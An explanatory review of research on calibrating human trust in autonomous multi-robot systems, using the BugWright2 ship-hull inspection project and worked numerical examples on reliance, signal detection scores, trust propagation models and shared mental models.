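# Calibrating human trust in autonomous multi-robot systems: shared mental models, cross-training and debriefing

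## What calibrated trust means when several people work with several robots

Trust calibration is the process by which a person's trust in a machine comes to match what the machine can do. Muir wrote in 1987 that someone who supervises an automatic system has to learn how trustworthy it is, set their trust at that level and use the system accordingly. Cancro, Pan and Foulds quote this passage in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (2022) as the original work on the subject. Much of the research since Muir has studied one person working with one machine. In multi-robot systems, by contrast, machines that differ in kind and reliability share a job, and people with different duties depend on the result.

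BugWright2, a European Union research project that ran from January 2020 to March 2024 according to the project page *BUGWRIGHT2*, developed such a system for ship hulls. Shipowners usually lift a vessel out of the water and put up scaffolding so that inspectors can examine the steel at arm's length. The aim was for robots to do some of this inspection while the ship lay at quay loading its next cargo, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* from CORDIS, the EU's service for research results. Aerial drones and small autonomous underwater vehicles were to survey the hull while crawlers on magnetic wheels drove over its surface. Some of the robots measured the thickness of the plates to find corrosion. The team tested the technology on a mock-up hull at sea and on a Portuguese navy ship close to decommissioning, as CORDIS's *Robot inspections could transform maritime operations* recounts.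 Some classification societies, which develop and apply maritime standards, accepted robotic inspection as a viable procedure. Shipowners cannot get insurance if they use a procedure that these societies have not validated.

Operators, supervisors, safety inspectors and the roboticists who built the robots all have to decide how much to trust them, but their mistakes have different consequences. An operator who misjudges a drone may lose it, while an inspector who accepts a wrong thickness reading may pass a ship with a plate that is too thin.

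### Trust, reliance and why they come apart

The usual definitions come from *Trust in Automation* by Lee and See (2004). They define trust as the attitude of a person (the trustor) who expects an agent (the trustee) to help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a robot to act or taking over from it. Trust is calibrated when it corresponds to the machine's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds them, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators distrusted automated controllers, rejected them and lost their benefits.

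Two more terms from the same paper matter when there is more than one robot. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability between two machines produces only a small difference in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular component or moment. A person with high functional specificity judges each function on its own abilities, rather than having one opinion of the whole system. High temporal specificity means that trust changes as conditions change, for instance when the wind picks up and a drone's pictures blur.

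Trust influences whether people rely on automation but doesn't determine it. Lee and See draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from using automation they trust, as when an operator has no time to engage an automatic function or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. People who trust a machine may also trust themselves more. Conversely, an inspector who doubts a drone's report may accept it because checking would mean putting up a scaffold. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance are generally positively correlated, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely, and that workload, risk, the environment and the automation's performance all affect the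 decision to rely on automation.

Trust is therefore hard to infer from behaviour. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, two people can make the same yes-or-no decision to rely on a system while one thinks it trustworthy and the other does not. The problem is probably worse with several robots, because an operator who is busy with one crawler leaves the others alone, which looks the same as trust in a log of interventions.

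### A crawler and a drone

In a hypothetical example, a crawler measures plate thickness and gets 95% of its readings right, while a drone reports coating damage and gets 80% of its reports right. An inspector who has worked with both estimates that each is right 90% of the time, and so undertrusts the crawler by 5 points and overtrusts the drone by 10. A researcher who asked only about "the robots" would almost entirely miss these errors, because the inspector's 90% is close to 87.5%, the average of the two true figures.

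How much harm the mistake does depends on costs. Suppose that checking a report by hand takes 15 minutes and always gives the right answer, and that an error nobody catches costs *L* minutes of later work. Accepting a report from a robot that is right with probability *p* then costs (1 − *p*) × *L* minutes on average. The inspector should accept it when that is less than 15, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{15}{L}$$

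The inspector applies this rule correctly, but puts in 90% for both robots.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Accept if the robot is right more often than | Best policy | What the inspector does | Avoidable cost over 100 reports from each robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 75% | Accept both | Accepts both | None |
| 100 minutes | 85% | Accept crawler, check drone | Accepts both | 500 minutes |
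| 200 minutes | 92.5% | Accept crawler, check drone | Checks both | 500 minutes |

When errors are cheap, the inspector is wrong about both robots and makes every decision correctly. At 100 minutes the overtrust in the drone does all the damage and the undertrust in the crawler does none. At 200 it is the reverse. (If the inspector's own checks are right only with probability *q*, the threshold drops to *q* − 15/*L*, so at 97% the middle row's 85% becomes 82%. People who overrate their own checking will check too much even if they have the robot exactly right.)

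Even a correct figure for a system's average accuracy is only a crude guide to when to trust it. Cancro and colleagues observe that 99% accuracy in testing does not help a supervisor tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred where the system fails, or whether it even resembles the test cases. Suppose that 70 of every 100 drone reports come from dry plates and 66 of those are right, while only 14 of the 30 from wet plates are. If checking a report takes 15 minutes and accepting a wrong one loses 100, an inspector who knows this difference can accept the dry reports, check the wet ones and spend 850 minutes in all, compared with 1,500 for checking everything. An inspector who accepts 70 reports at random and checks the other 30 spends 1,850 minutes on average.

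In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of loss. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the machine when the two disagree, and compare the person's payoff with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. *Reliance loss* is the payoff lost by following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* is the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases. Applied to accepting and checking, these definitions give the random inspector the ideal reliance level of 70% and no reliance loss, so the whole 1,000 minutes is discrimination loss. Telling this inspector to trust the drone less would be the wrong remedy, because the inspector needs to learn that the drone is unreliable on wet plates.

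### How researchers measure calibration

The most direct method is to compare the success rate a person expects with the rate the machine achieves. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, call the machine's true probability of success *P*<sub>auto</sub> and the user's estimate of it *P*<sub>trust</sub>. Users overtrust the machine when *P*<sub>trust</sub> > *P*<sub>auto</sub> and undertrust it when *P*<sub>trust</sub> < *P*<sub>auto</sub>. Because the estimate is hard to measure while someone is working, they infer it from the user's choices, using a third quantity, *P*<sub>man</sub>, the user's probability of success when doing the task by hand. A user who hands over the task presumably thinks the machine is more likely to succeed. If the machine is in fact less likely to succeed than the user, the choice counts as overtrust.

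They used this method in an online simulation in which 116 people inspected roads for potholes and decided at each checkpoint whether to leave the inspection to a drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad, and the experimenters designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time by eye. This made leaving the work to the drone in bad weather a mistake. Nobody at a shipyard can set these accuracies in advance, so it is harder to tell there which choices are mistakes. The method also misses any error in trust that doesn't change the choice. If the inspector in the example could spot coating damage only 75% of the time, handing the job to the 80% drone would be sensible, and the method would not detect the 10 points of overtrust.

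Finding out how often a robot is actually right also takes more checking than one might expect. For a drone that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error after 50 verified reports is about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell 80% from 90%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, scores each decision against the truth. Accepting a correct report is a hit and rejecting it a miss; accepting a wrong report is a false alarm and rejecting it a correct rejection. From the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* come two numbers:

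$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. *d′* measures how well the person tells correct reports from wrong ones, and *c* measures how far they lean toward accepting reports (negative) or rejecting them (positive). The inspector who sorts wet plates from dry accepts 66 of the 80 correct reports and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8 and a *c* close to zero. The random inspector also accepts 70 reports in total, but accepts correct and wrong ones at the same 70% rate, which gives a *d′* of zero.

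Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, scored people this way on ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. Those pooled rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly 0.6, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and leaned towards ignoring both. None of the tasks involved a robot, and each person had one source of advice, so the figures may not hold on a ship. The method should carry over if people are scored separately for each robot.

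How readily people should trust a robot's output depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes calibrated trust this way, with over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for what is at risk and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It reverses the labels so that catching an error counts as a hit, and warns that a test that counts only caught errors rewards people who suspect everything. It also notes that when there are few errors, people often catch all or none of them, which makes the *z*-score of their hit rate infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. A well-run drone inspection may produce no more than three errors, and an inspector who catches all three would then score 3.5 out of 4.

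A single score can also mix two habits, because acting on an alarm and holding off when there is none are somewhat independent responses. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures them separately, by how far a person shifts their own threshold for seeing a problem after the system signals "alarm" and after it signals "all is well". Someone could take every corrosion warning from a crawler seriously and still refuse to believe its clean readings. None of these scores measures the attitude behind the decision. They also fit robots that deliver separate reports better than robots that keep moving, because when an operator leaves a drone alone for twenty minutes, it isn't obvious how many times they have decided to rely on it.

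Researchers mostly measure trust as an attitude by asking people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty measures, sixteen of them kinds of self-report. The most common were scales that researchers had made up for their own study, often with a single item on how much the person trusted the system. The most common scale with a published source is a 12-item checklist on which people rate such things as the system's reliability and whether it is deceptive. The review covers one operator with either one machine or several that the operator sees as a collective, so it offers little help in getting separate scores for a crawler and a drone from each of several people. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that self-reports are also subject to recall bias and match actual reliance imperfectly.

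The larger difficulty is that a questionnaire measures how much people trust a robot, but not how well the robot performs. A score of 6 out of 7 may be too high for the drone and too low for the crawler. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance. It had no such evidence, so it used users' own judgement of whether their trust fitted the system. The inspector who puts both robots at 90% would presumably judge that this trust fits both.

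An intervention can change people's trust in a robot and make that trust less well calibrated. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) give a clear example in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*. They ran an online search game in which players decided each round, before seeing the result, whether to add a robot's finds to the team's score. In one version the robot lost points every time, then apologised and promised to do better, and the number of players who accepted its finds rose from 10 to 18. In another it gained points every time but announced that it would not identify targets accurately, and acceptance fell from 23 to 13. Both messages moved people away from the decision that was better for the team's score. The results are preliminary, the groups were small, and the paper reports that players ignored the messages after two rounds. Still, a study that reports only higher trust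 after a briefing or a new display can't rule out that calibration got worse.

### Counting the relations

Take four people and three robots. Each person has some degree of trust in each robot, which makes 12 relations. Each person also trusts each of the other three people to some degree, and since the operator may trust the inspector more than the inspector trusts the operator, that makes 12 more. For *m* people and *n* robots the total is

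$$mn + m(m-1)$$

which comes to 24. A fourth robot would add four relations. A fifth person would add eleven, so on this count people complicate the picture faster than robots do. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, go further and let a person, an artificial agent or a whole team stand on either side of the relation. If the robots also keep some estimate of how dependable the people and the other robots are, the seven members have 42 relations between them, before anyone forms an opinion of the team as a unit.

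Only the 12 trust relationships between people and robots can be calibrated or miscalibrated in the sense of this example. If each robot both navigates and measures, in both clear and poor conditions, those 12 become 48 levels of trust to get right. Establishing the robots' true success rates with fifty verified cases for each combination of robot, task and condition would take 600 checks, and would still leave those wide margins. No inspection team will do this. People will fill the gaps by generalising from one robot to another and from each other's reactions, and this is how trust spreads through a team, whether or not it is warranted.

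### The thesis of the BugWright2 roadmap

Schroepfer, Schauffel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* that one of the best ways to calibrate trust when several people work with several robots is to give everyone an accurate, shared mental model of the robots, meaning a common working understanding of what each one does, how to use it and what it needs. They argue that people start with very different ideas of the same robot. Explanation and discussion reveal and reduce these differences, but in their view experience then makes people's ideas diverge again, so the correction has to continue. They propose cross-training, in which, for instance, the roboticists explain each robot's abilities as a role in the mission. They also propose briefings and debriefings, joint diagrams of tasks such as measuring plate thickness, and an interface that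 shows each person the same current state of the robots in a form suited to their work.

The reasoning is plausible and addresses the right gap. In the example above, an inspector who learned from the roboticists that the drone fails on wet plates would save hundreds of minutes. But sharing a model is not enough, because the model can be wrong. If four people all put the drone at 90%, they share the same model and all overtrust the drone. A confident briefing could cause this as easily as correct it. Even an accurate model may not change behaviour if the operator has no time to act on it.

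Schroepfer and colleagues write that continued debriefings in their project led to greater cohesion and better-calibrated trust. Their paper is a short experience report with no trust ratings, no success rates for the robots and no comparison with a team that went without the debriefings, so it cannot show that trust became better calibrated or that shared mental models were the cause. A proper test would record what each person expects of each robot before and after the training, compare those expectations with the robot's verified record in the same conditions, and log what the person then does. Until someone runs such a test on a team of several people and several robots, the thesis rests on experiments on the separate methods, many of them with one person and one robot.

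## How trust spreads between robots and between people

An inspector who rates a crawler and a drone at the same 90% may be showing what psychologists call *system-wide trust*, which means forming a single opinion of a group of machines, so that a failure by one lowers trust in the others. Someone with *component-specific trust* judges each machine by its own record. Nobody has a good theory of when people do which. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people lost trust in it but not in the other two. Most of the later experiments found system-wide trust instead.

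### One bad machine among good ones

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a tracking task that stood in for flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to pool their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 paper by Keller and Rice in which the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid again reduced trust in a reliable one beside it.

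When there are only two gauges, the unreliable aid is half the system, so it is understandable that people judge the aids as a group to some extent. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in 2013. Some participants in the eight-gauge experiment had one aid that was right only 70% of the time, and they still judged the aids as a group. False alarms spread distrust further than missed faults did, perhaps because a false alarm is harder to overlook.

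When trust spreads across a group, people can trust a faulty machine too much as well as trust good machines too little. Suppose a person trusts every aid according to the group's average reliability. With one perfect aid and one that is right 70% of the time, the average is 85%, so the person undertrusts the good aid by 15 points and overtrusts the faulty one by 15. With seven perfect aids and the same faulty one, the average is about 96%, so the person undertrusts each good aid by only 4 points but overtrusts the faulty one by 26. Pure averaging would therefore mostly hide a faulty robot in a large fleet. The people in these experiments did not average completely, since they usually lost more trust in the faulty aid than in the others.

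In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) studied the question with vehicles instead of gauges. Their participants supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate, people rated the other three, which were always right, as less trustworthy. Participants also checked more images, spent longer on them and made more mistakes, even though the experimenters had given them information about performance.

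*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment with the same set-up and 161 students. For some students, one of the four drones was right 70% of the time, and for the rest all four were always right. Students could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before accepting a drone's label. Half of them learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response. Among students who had the less accurate drone, those without this information trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Those who had it gave trust ratings closer to the drones' actual reliability but were barely more accurate at the task.

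This is one of the few experiments here that compares trust with known reliability, and its result is partly encouraging for briefings. It also suggests that people sometimes trust all the drones in a system alike only because they don't know which one is unreliable. The uninformed students could identify the bad drone only by checking photographs and counting its errors, so they had little reason to rate one drone below another.

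The surveys by Rice and colleagues can be read the same way. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and then to rate their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. Trust in the other devices was lower than it was in a group that imagined an uneventful flight. A second survey of 120 people, about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, gave a similar result. People who said that failing automation makes them feel negative lost more trust in the unrelated devices, and this feeling accounted for about a fifth of the variation. But the participants knew nothing about those devices, and a broken warning light may be fair evidence that someone has neglected the car.

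Robots that share software or sensors can share faults. Shaw points out that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only if the machines differ. Suppose one of several identical crawlers starts giving bad readings, and there is an even chance that the fault is in software they all run. If it is, the other crawlers are right 70% of the time instead of 95%. An inspector should then lower their estimate of the others' accuracy to 82.5%. If one of the others then gives ten readings that hand checks confirm, the chance that it has the fault falls to about 5%, and the inspector should raise the estimate for that crawler to 94%. It is therefore reasonable to generalise from one robot's fault to the others until they have built up good records of their own.

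Making robots look different does not seem to be enough to stop people from judging them as a single system. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and others in which people still applied system-wide trust to four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. In their own experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home with four components, each adjusting the lights in one room. All four worked perfectly in the first half, but one worked only 60% of the time in the second. Trust changed for every room when a single voice assistant spoke for the whole house, but fell only for the faulty room when each room had its own named voice.

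The voices did not, however, change what people did. Students in both groups reduced their use of only the faulty component. Shaw similarly found that information improved trust ratings but did little for performance. Measuring only attitudes would have overstated the effects of both the voices and the information. A smart home is also a forgiving place to test trust, since resetting a lamp by hand takes a moment, whereas checking a hull plate may require scaffolding.

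For a mission with crawlers and drones, a sensible guess is that people will find it easier to judge crawlers separately from drones than to judge each crawler separately. The results from the pasteurisation plant and the gauges are consistent with that guess, but none of these experiments compared the two cases directly.

### When the other operator's robot breaks down

All of these experiments put one person in charge of the machines. An experiment published in 2022 instead used three-person teams, 22 in all, which carried out reconnaissance missions in the video game Minecraft. In each team, two operators each supervised a robotic combat vehicle, and a coordinator tracked the mission. Experimenters secretly controlled the vehicles' supposedly autonomous functions. After each of six phases, the operators rated on a seven-point scale how much they could rely on their own vehicle, the other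 operator, the coordinator and the team.

In the third phase, one vehicle broke down and the other had to come to its aid. Among the operators in one of the two roles, average trust in their own vehicle fell from 6.1 to 5.0, then recovered by the fifth phase. Their trust in the team stayed at 6.5 throughout the breakdown, so a general question about the team can miss a drop of more than a point in trust in a robot. Yet in 18 of the 22 teams, the other operator's vehicle was the one that had broken down. Distrust may have spread from the broken vehicle to the working one, or operators may have resented the detour. Nobody rated the other operator's vehicle, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The experiment also did not compare the ratings with any measure of the vehicles' reliability, so we can't tell whether the operators' trust was well calibrated.

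### Learning about a robot from other people

Most people at a shipyard will see little of any one robot and will judge it by how people who know it better react. Schroepfer and colleagues describe an observer who watches a robot move erratically. The observer might normally think it defective, but sees that the operator is in a normal state and concludes that the robot is supposed to move like that. They use this example to illustrate how a group of people and robots differs from one person with one robot, but they did not measure the effect.

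How much an operator's calm should reassure the observer depends on how likely the operator would be to look calm if the robot were faulty. Say the observer thinks there is an even chance of a fault. An operator who watches the robot closely looks calm 95% of the time when it is working and 20% of the time when it isn't. Seeing this operator look calm should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the robot is working from 50% to 83%. An operator who is busy with another robot might look calm 95% of the time when this one is working and 90% of the time when it isn't. The estimate should then rise only to 51%, but an observer on the quay can't tell from the operator's expression which case applies.

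A colleague's accurate opinion of a robot can also mislead someone who uses the robot in different conditions. The drone's reports, for example, are right 94% of the time on dry plates and 47% on wet ones. An operator who has flown it only over dry plates will say, accurately, that it is excellent. An inspector who relies on that opinion to judge a wet section will overtrust the drone by 47 percentage points. The operator would have helped by mentioning that all of those flights were over dry plates.

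People also count the same opinion twice. If a supervisor trusts the drone because the operator does, an inspector who asks both of them hears one person's evidence but will probably treat it as two people's. Four people who agree about a robot may all be relying on one person's observations, and to an outsider their agreement looks the same as the shared understanding that briefings are meant to produce.

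### The Trust Inference and Propagation model

In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) describe this kind of learning with equations. They call their Trust Inference and Propagation model the first mathematical model of trust for teams of several people and several robots. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) noted that very little research had yet looked at trust in such teams.

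The model treats a person's trust in a robot as a number between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust), drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves over that range, with a shape that depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Here *α* acts as a running tally of good experiences with the robot and *β* as a tally of bad ones. The expected trust is the good share of the total:

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

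After a person works with the robot directly, both tallies grow. If the robot was right in a share *p* of cases,

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + s\,p, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + f\,(1-p)$$

where *s* and *f* are how much weight this person gives to successes and failures. The second kind of update happens when a teammate says how much they trust the robot. Write *t*<sub>own</sub> for the person's own trust in the robot, *t*<sub>mate</sub> for the trust the teammate reports, and *w* for the person's trust in that teammate. Then

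$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \hat{s}\,w\,[t_{\text{mate}} - t_{\text{own}}]^+, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \hat{f}\,w\,[t_{\text{own}} - t_{\text{mate}}]^+$$

The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero, so each report changes only one tally. A teammate who trusts the robot more than the listener does adds to the good tally, and one who trusts it less adds to the bad tally. The weights *ŝ* and *f̂* are again specific to each person.

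Suppose an inspector starts with *α* = 4 and *β* = 1 for a drone, gives failures twice the weight of successes (*s* = 1, *f* = 2), and uses *f̂* = 4 for bad reports. The inspector's trust in the operator is 0.9. For simplicity, the inspector's stated trust always equals the expected value.

| Event | *α* | *β* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Inspector sees the drone get 6 of 10 right | 4.60 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
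| Operator reports trust of 0.50 | 4.60 | 2.59 | 0.64 |
| Operator repeats it | 4.60 | 3.09 | 0.60 |
| Operator repeats it again | 4.60 | 3.44 | 0.57 |

In the third row, the gap between the two people is 0.22, so the bad tally grows by 4 × 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.79. If the inspector's trust in the operator had been only 0.3, expected trust would have ended that row at 0.69 instead of 0.64.

If the drone is right 60% of the time and trust of 0.60 is the matching level, the first two reports bring the inspector's trust to that level and the third pushes it past. If the drone is right 80% of the time and had a bad day, every report moves the inspector's trust further from the right level. The update moves the listener's trust towards the teammate's, regardless of what the teammate has seen. Repeating an opinion therefore moves trust again, even though nobody has learned anything new. Agreement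 has no effect, although a person who hears a second independent observer confirm their view has good reason to hold it more firmly.

Direct experience doesn't guarantee calibration in this model either. Guo and colleagues prove that trust settles down after repeated interactions, but it need not settle at the right level. With direct experience alone, the tallies give

$$\mu \to \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

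which equals *p* only when successes and failures weigh the same. The inspector above, who weighs failures double, would end up at 0.82 for a drone that is right 90% of the time and 0.43 for one that is right 60% of the time. More hours with the robots would not close those gaps.

To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two simulated drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly assigned each person one of the drones, and they had three seconds to examine each of ten locations. A screen then showed how many correct choices the person and the drone had made. Each person rated the drone they had just used and passed the rating to their partner. They then rated the partner and the drone the partner had used.

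The full model reproduced people's ratings with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version without the teammate's reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. This is decent evidence that people take account of what a partner says about a robot, but weaker evidence for these particular equations, because Guo and colleagues tested the model on the same ratings they fitted it to, and the full version had six adjustable numbers per person and drone while the simpler one had four. The procedure also prompted people to reconsider a drone just after seeing their partner's score for it, whereas in a shipyard they might never hear the score or might ignore it.

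The paper tests how well the model tracks trust, but does not report whether hearing from a partner brought people's trust closer to 90% and 60%, although the experiment collected the data to check this. The model includes people's influence on each other, but has no term for what an inspector learns about one drone when another fails. A model of a whole inspection team would need to add this system-wide effect.

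### Trust in swarms

In a swarm, many robots coordinate among themselves and the operator steers the group. The operator can hardly judge each robot by its own record, and doing so may be pointless if the robots can make up for one another's failures. System-wide trust therefore suits swarms best, but the operator still has to work out from the group's movement whether the swarm is doing well.

In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) suggest that people may judge robot swarms by the wrong cues. They simulated ten small robots looking for a hidden target area, and varied the robots' speed, their spacing and how long each one broadcast the target's location. Ninety observers each watched 15 of the resulting 125 swarms and rated how warm and competent each swarm seemed and how much they would like it as a teammate. The observers knew the aim was for all the robots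 to reach the target as fast as possible. Swarms that spread out more seemed more competent, and swarms that broadcast for longer seemed warmer. The robots' speed affected neither rating, although it affected how quickly the swarm finished.

Perceived competence (standardised coefficient 0.92) and warmth (0.74) predicted the observers' preferences far better than finishing time did (0.12). The coefficient for finishing time probably understates its role, since a fast finish may make a swarm look more competent. Preference is also different from trust, but an operator who picks the swarm that looks well organised could easily pick a slow one.

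In 2017, Nam, Walker and colleagues studied how to predict an operator's trust in a swarm. Models from 2025 deal with *asymmetry*, the tendency for trust to fall faster than it rises, or the reverse. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues built on a framework that three of them had presented that March. Fifty-one people supervised a simulated ring of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points.

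Their model predicts the next level of trust *T* from the current one and from recent performance *P*, which is positive when the robots are finding survivors faster than a benchmark based on their earlier rate:

$$T_{\text{next}} = A\,T + B\,P + G$$

The coefficients *A*, *B* and *G* take one set of values when *P* is negative and another when it is not, so bad news can affect trust differently from good news. The researchers then sorted people by their fitted values of *A*. About 59% responded in a roughly balanced way, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% gained trust quickly and lost it slowly.

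If those proportions hold up, two supervisors who watch the same swarm may come to trust it differently and need different corrections. The groups are tentative, though. In the model for the 33%, *B* is negative, so better performance lowers predicted trust, which suggests that something other than the survivor count was driving these people's ratings. The experiment also tracked how trust changed with the swarm's recent results without defining a correct level of trust, so it doesn't show whether trust was calibrated. Each swarm had only one supervisor, and the model doesn't account for a second person's opinion.

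### A simulation in which trust in bad robots stayed high

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated five people working with five robots for the equivalent of about 33 hours. Rules determined how each person's trust rose or fell in response to nearby events. Kalluri ran five scenarios 50 times each. The scenario with unreliable robots ended with the highest trust and the lowest task success rate, which Kalluri describes as a dangerous case of overtrust.

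| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |

The starting values explain most of this. Kalluri set trust to begin at 70 in the scenario with the worst robots and at 20 in the one with the best. But trust rose least with the worst robots and most with the best. In separate runs that changed only the robots' reliability, higher reliability produced higher trust.

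Trust rose even when the robots were 40% reliable, which is still strange. Kalluri had set each failure to lower trust 1.5 times as much as a success raised it, so robots that fail six times in ten should lose more than twice as much trust as they gain. In the simulation, they lost about half as much as they gained. Kalluri attributes this to the rules for repairing trust, which work through the robots' communication and transparency, but these rules may be too generous. Kalluri checked the model against a meta-analysis of experiments with people, and the strength of its effects fell within the expected range for four of eight factors. Its ratio of lost to gained trust averaged 0.31, whereas Kalluri expected 1.5 based on the meta-analysis.

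A simulation of this kind can show what follows from a set of assumptions. In this one, if a robot's messages restore trust whether or not its work succeeds, a team can go on trusting bad robots for days. This matters to anyone designing an interface that sends frequent messages. Testing whether people respond to such messages in this way requires a study with people. For instance, an experiment could start every team at a similar level of trust, give some teams a robot that fails often but reports cheerfully, and ask each person every hour how often they expect the robot to succeed.

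## What a shared mental model of a robot team contains and how it is kept accurate

A mental model of a robot is a person's understanding of what the robot can do, how it decides and when it fails. People use it to predict the result of an action before taking it. For example, an operator who knows that gusts push a drone off its line can predict gaps in its pictures before flying it. A shared mental model is the overlap between several people's models. Schroepfer and colleagues expect this overlap to calibrate trust, provided it is accurate. This is hard to achieve because nobody can observe the overlap directly and it goes out of date whenever the robots change.

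### What the team needs to know

In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse published the classic list of what a shared mental model contains, for teams of human experts. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues adapted it to robots in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (2013). The entries on the right are hypothetical examples for the ship-inspection team.

| Content | What it covers | Example entry |
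|---|---|---|
| Equipment | How tools work, what they are for, where they fail | The drone's coating reports are right 94% of the time on dry plates and 47% on wet ones |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies | If the drone reports damaged coating, the crawler measures that plate before anyone orders a repair |
| Team interaction | Roles, communication, who depends on whom | The operator tells the inspector which plates were wet, and the inspector decides whether a report stands |
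| Teammates | What each member knows and can do | The operator has flown the drone only over dry plates |

Ososky and colleagues note that an autonomous robot is both equipment and a team member, so it belongs in both the first and last rows. They also warn that people fill in missing entries from superficial cues. In one experiment they describe, people rated robots with spider legs as more aggressive than robots with wheels. In another, people assumed a Chinese-speaking robot would know more Chinese landmarks than an English-speaking one.

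Team members don't all need to know every entry, and teaching everyone the complete model would take a lot of time for knowledge that most of them would never use. An inspector doesn't need to know how to free a stuck crawler, as long as they know who can. Shared knowledge matters most where one person's work depends on another's, as with the wet plates in the third row.

### Agreeing and being right

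The *accuracy* of a mental model is how well it matches the real system, and *similarity* is how well team members' models match each other. Suppose an operator and an inspector in each of three teams estimate how often the drone is right on wet plates. The true figure is 47%.

| Team | Operator's estimate | Inspector's estimate | Gap between them | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 43 points |
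| B | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| C | 47% | 90% | 43 points | 21.5 points |

Team A agrees perfectly and has the largest error. If *x* and *y* are the two estimates and *t* is the truth, then

$$|x - y| \le |x - t| + |y - t|$$

If two people are each within 3 points of the truth, they must be within 6 points of each other, but two people who agree can be any distance from the truth. Making everyone's model accurate therefore also makes the models similar, whereas making them similar may only produce a team like Team A. Team C is arguably better placed than Team A even before anyone corrects the inspector, because its members will discover that at least one of them is wrong as soon as they compare figures.

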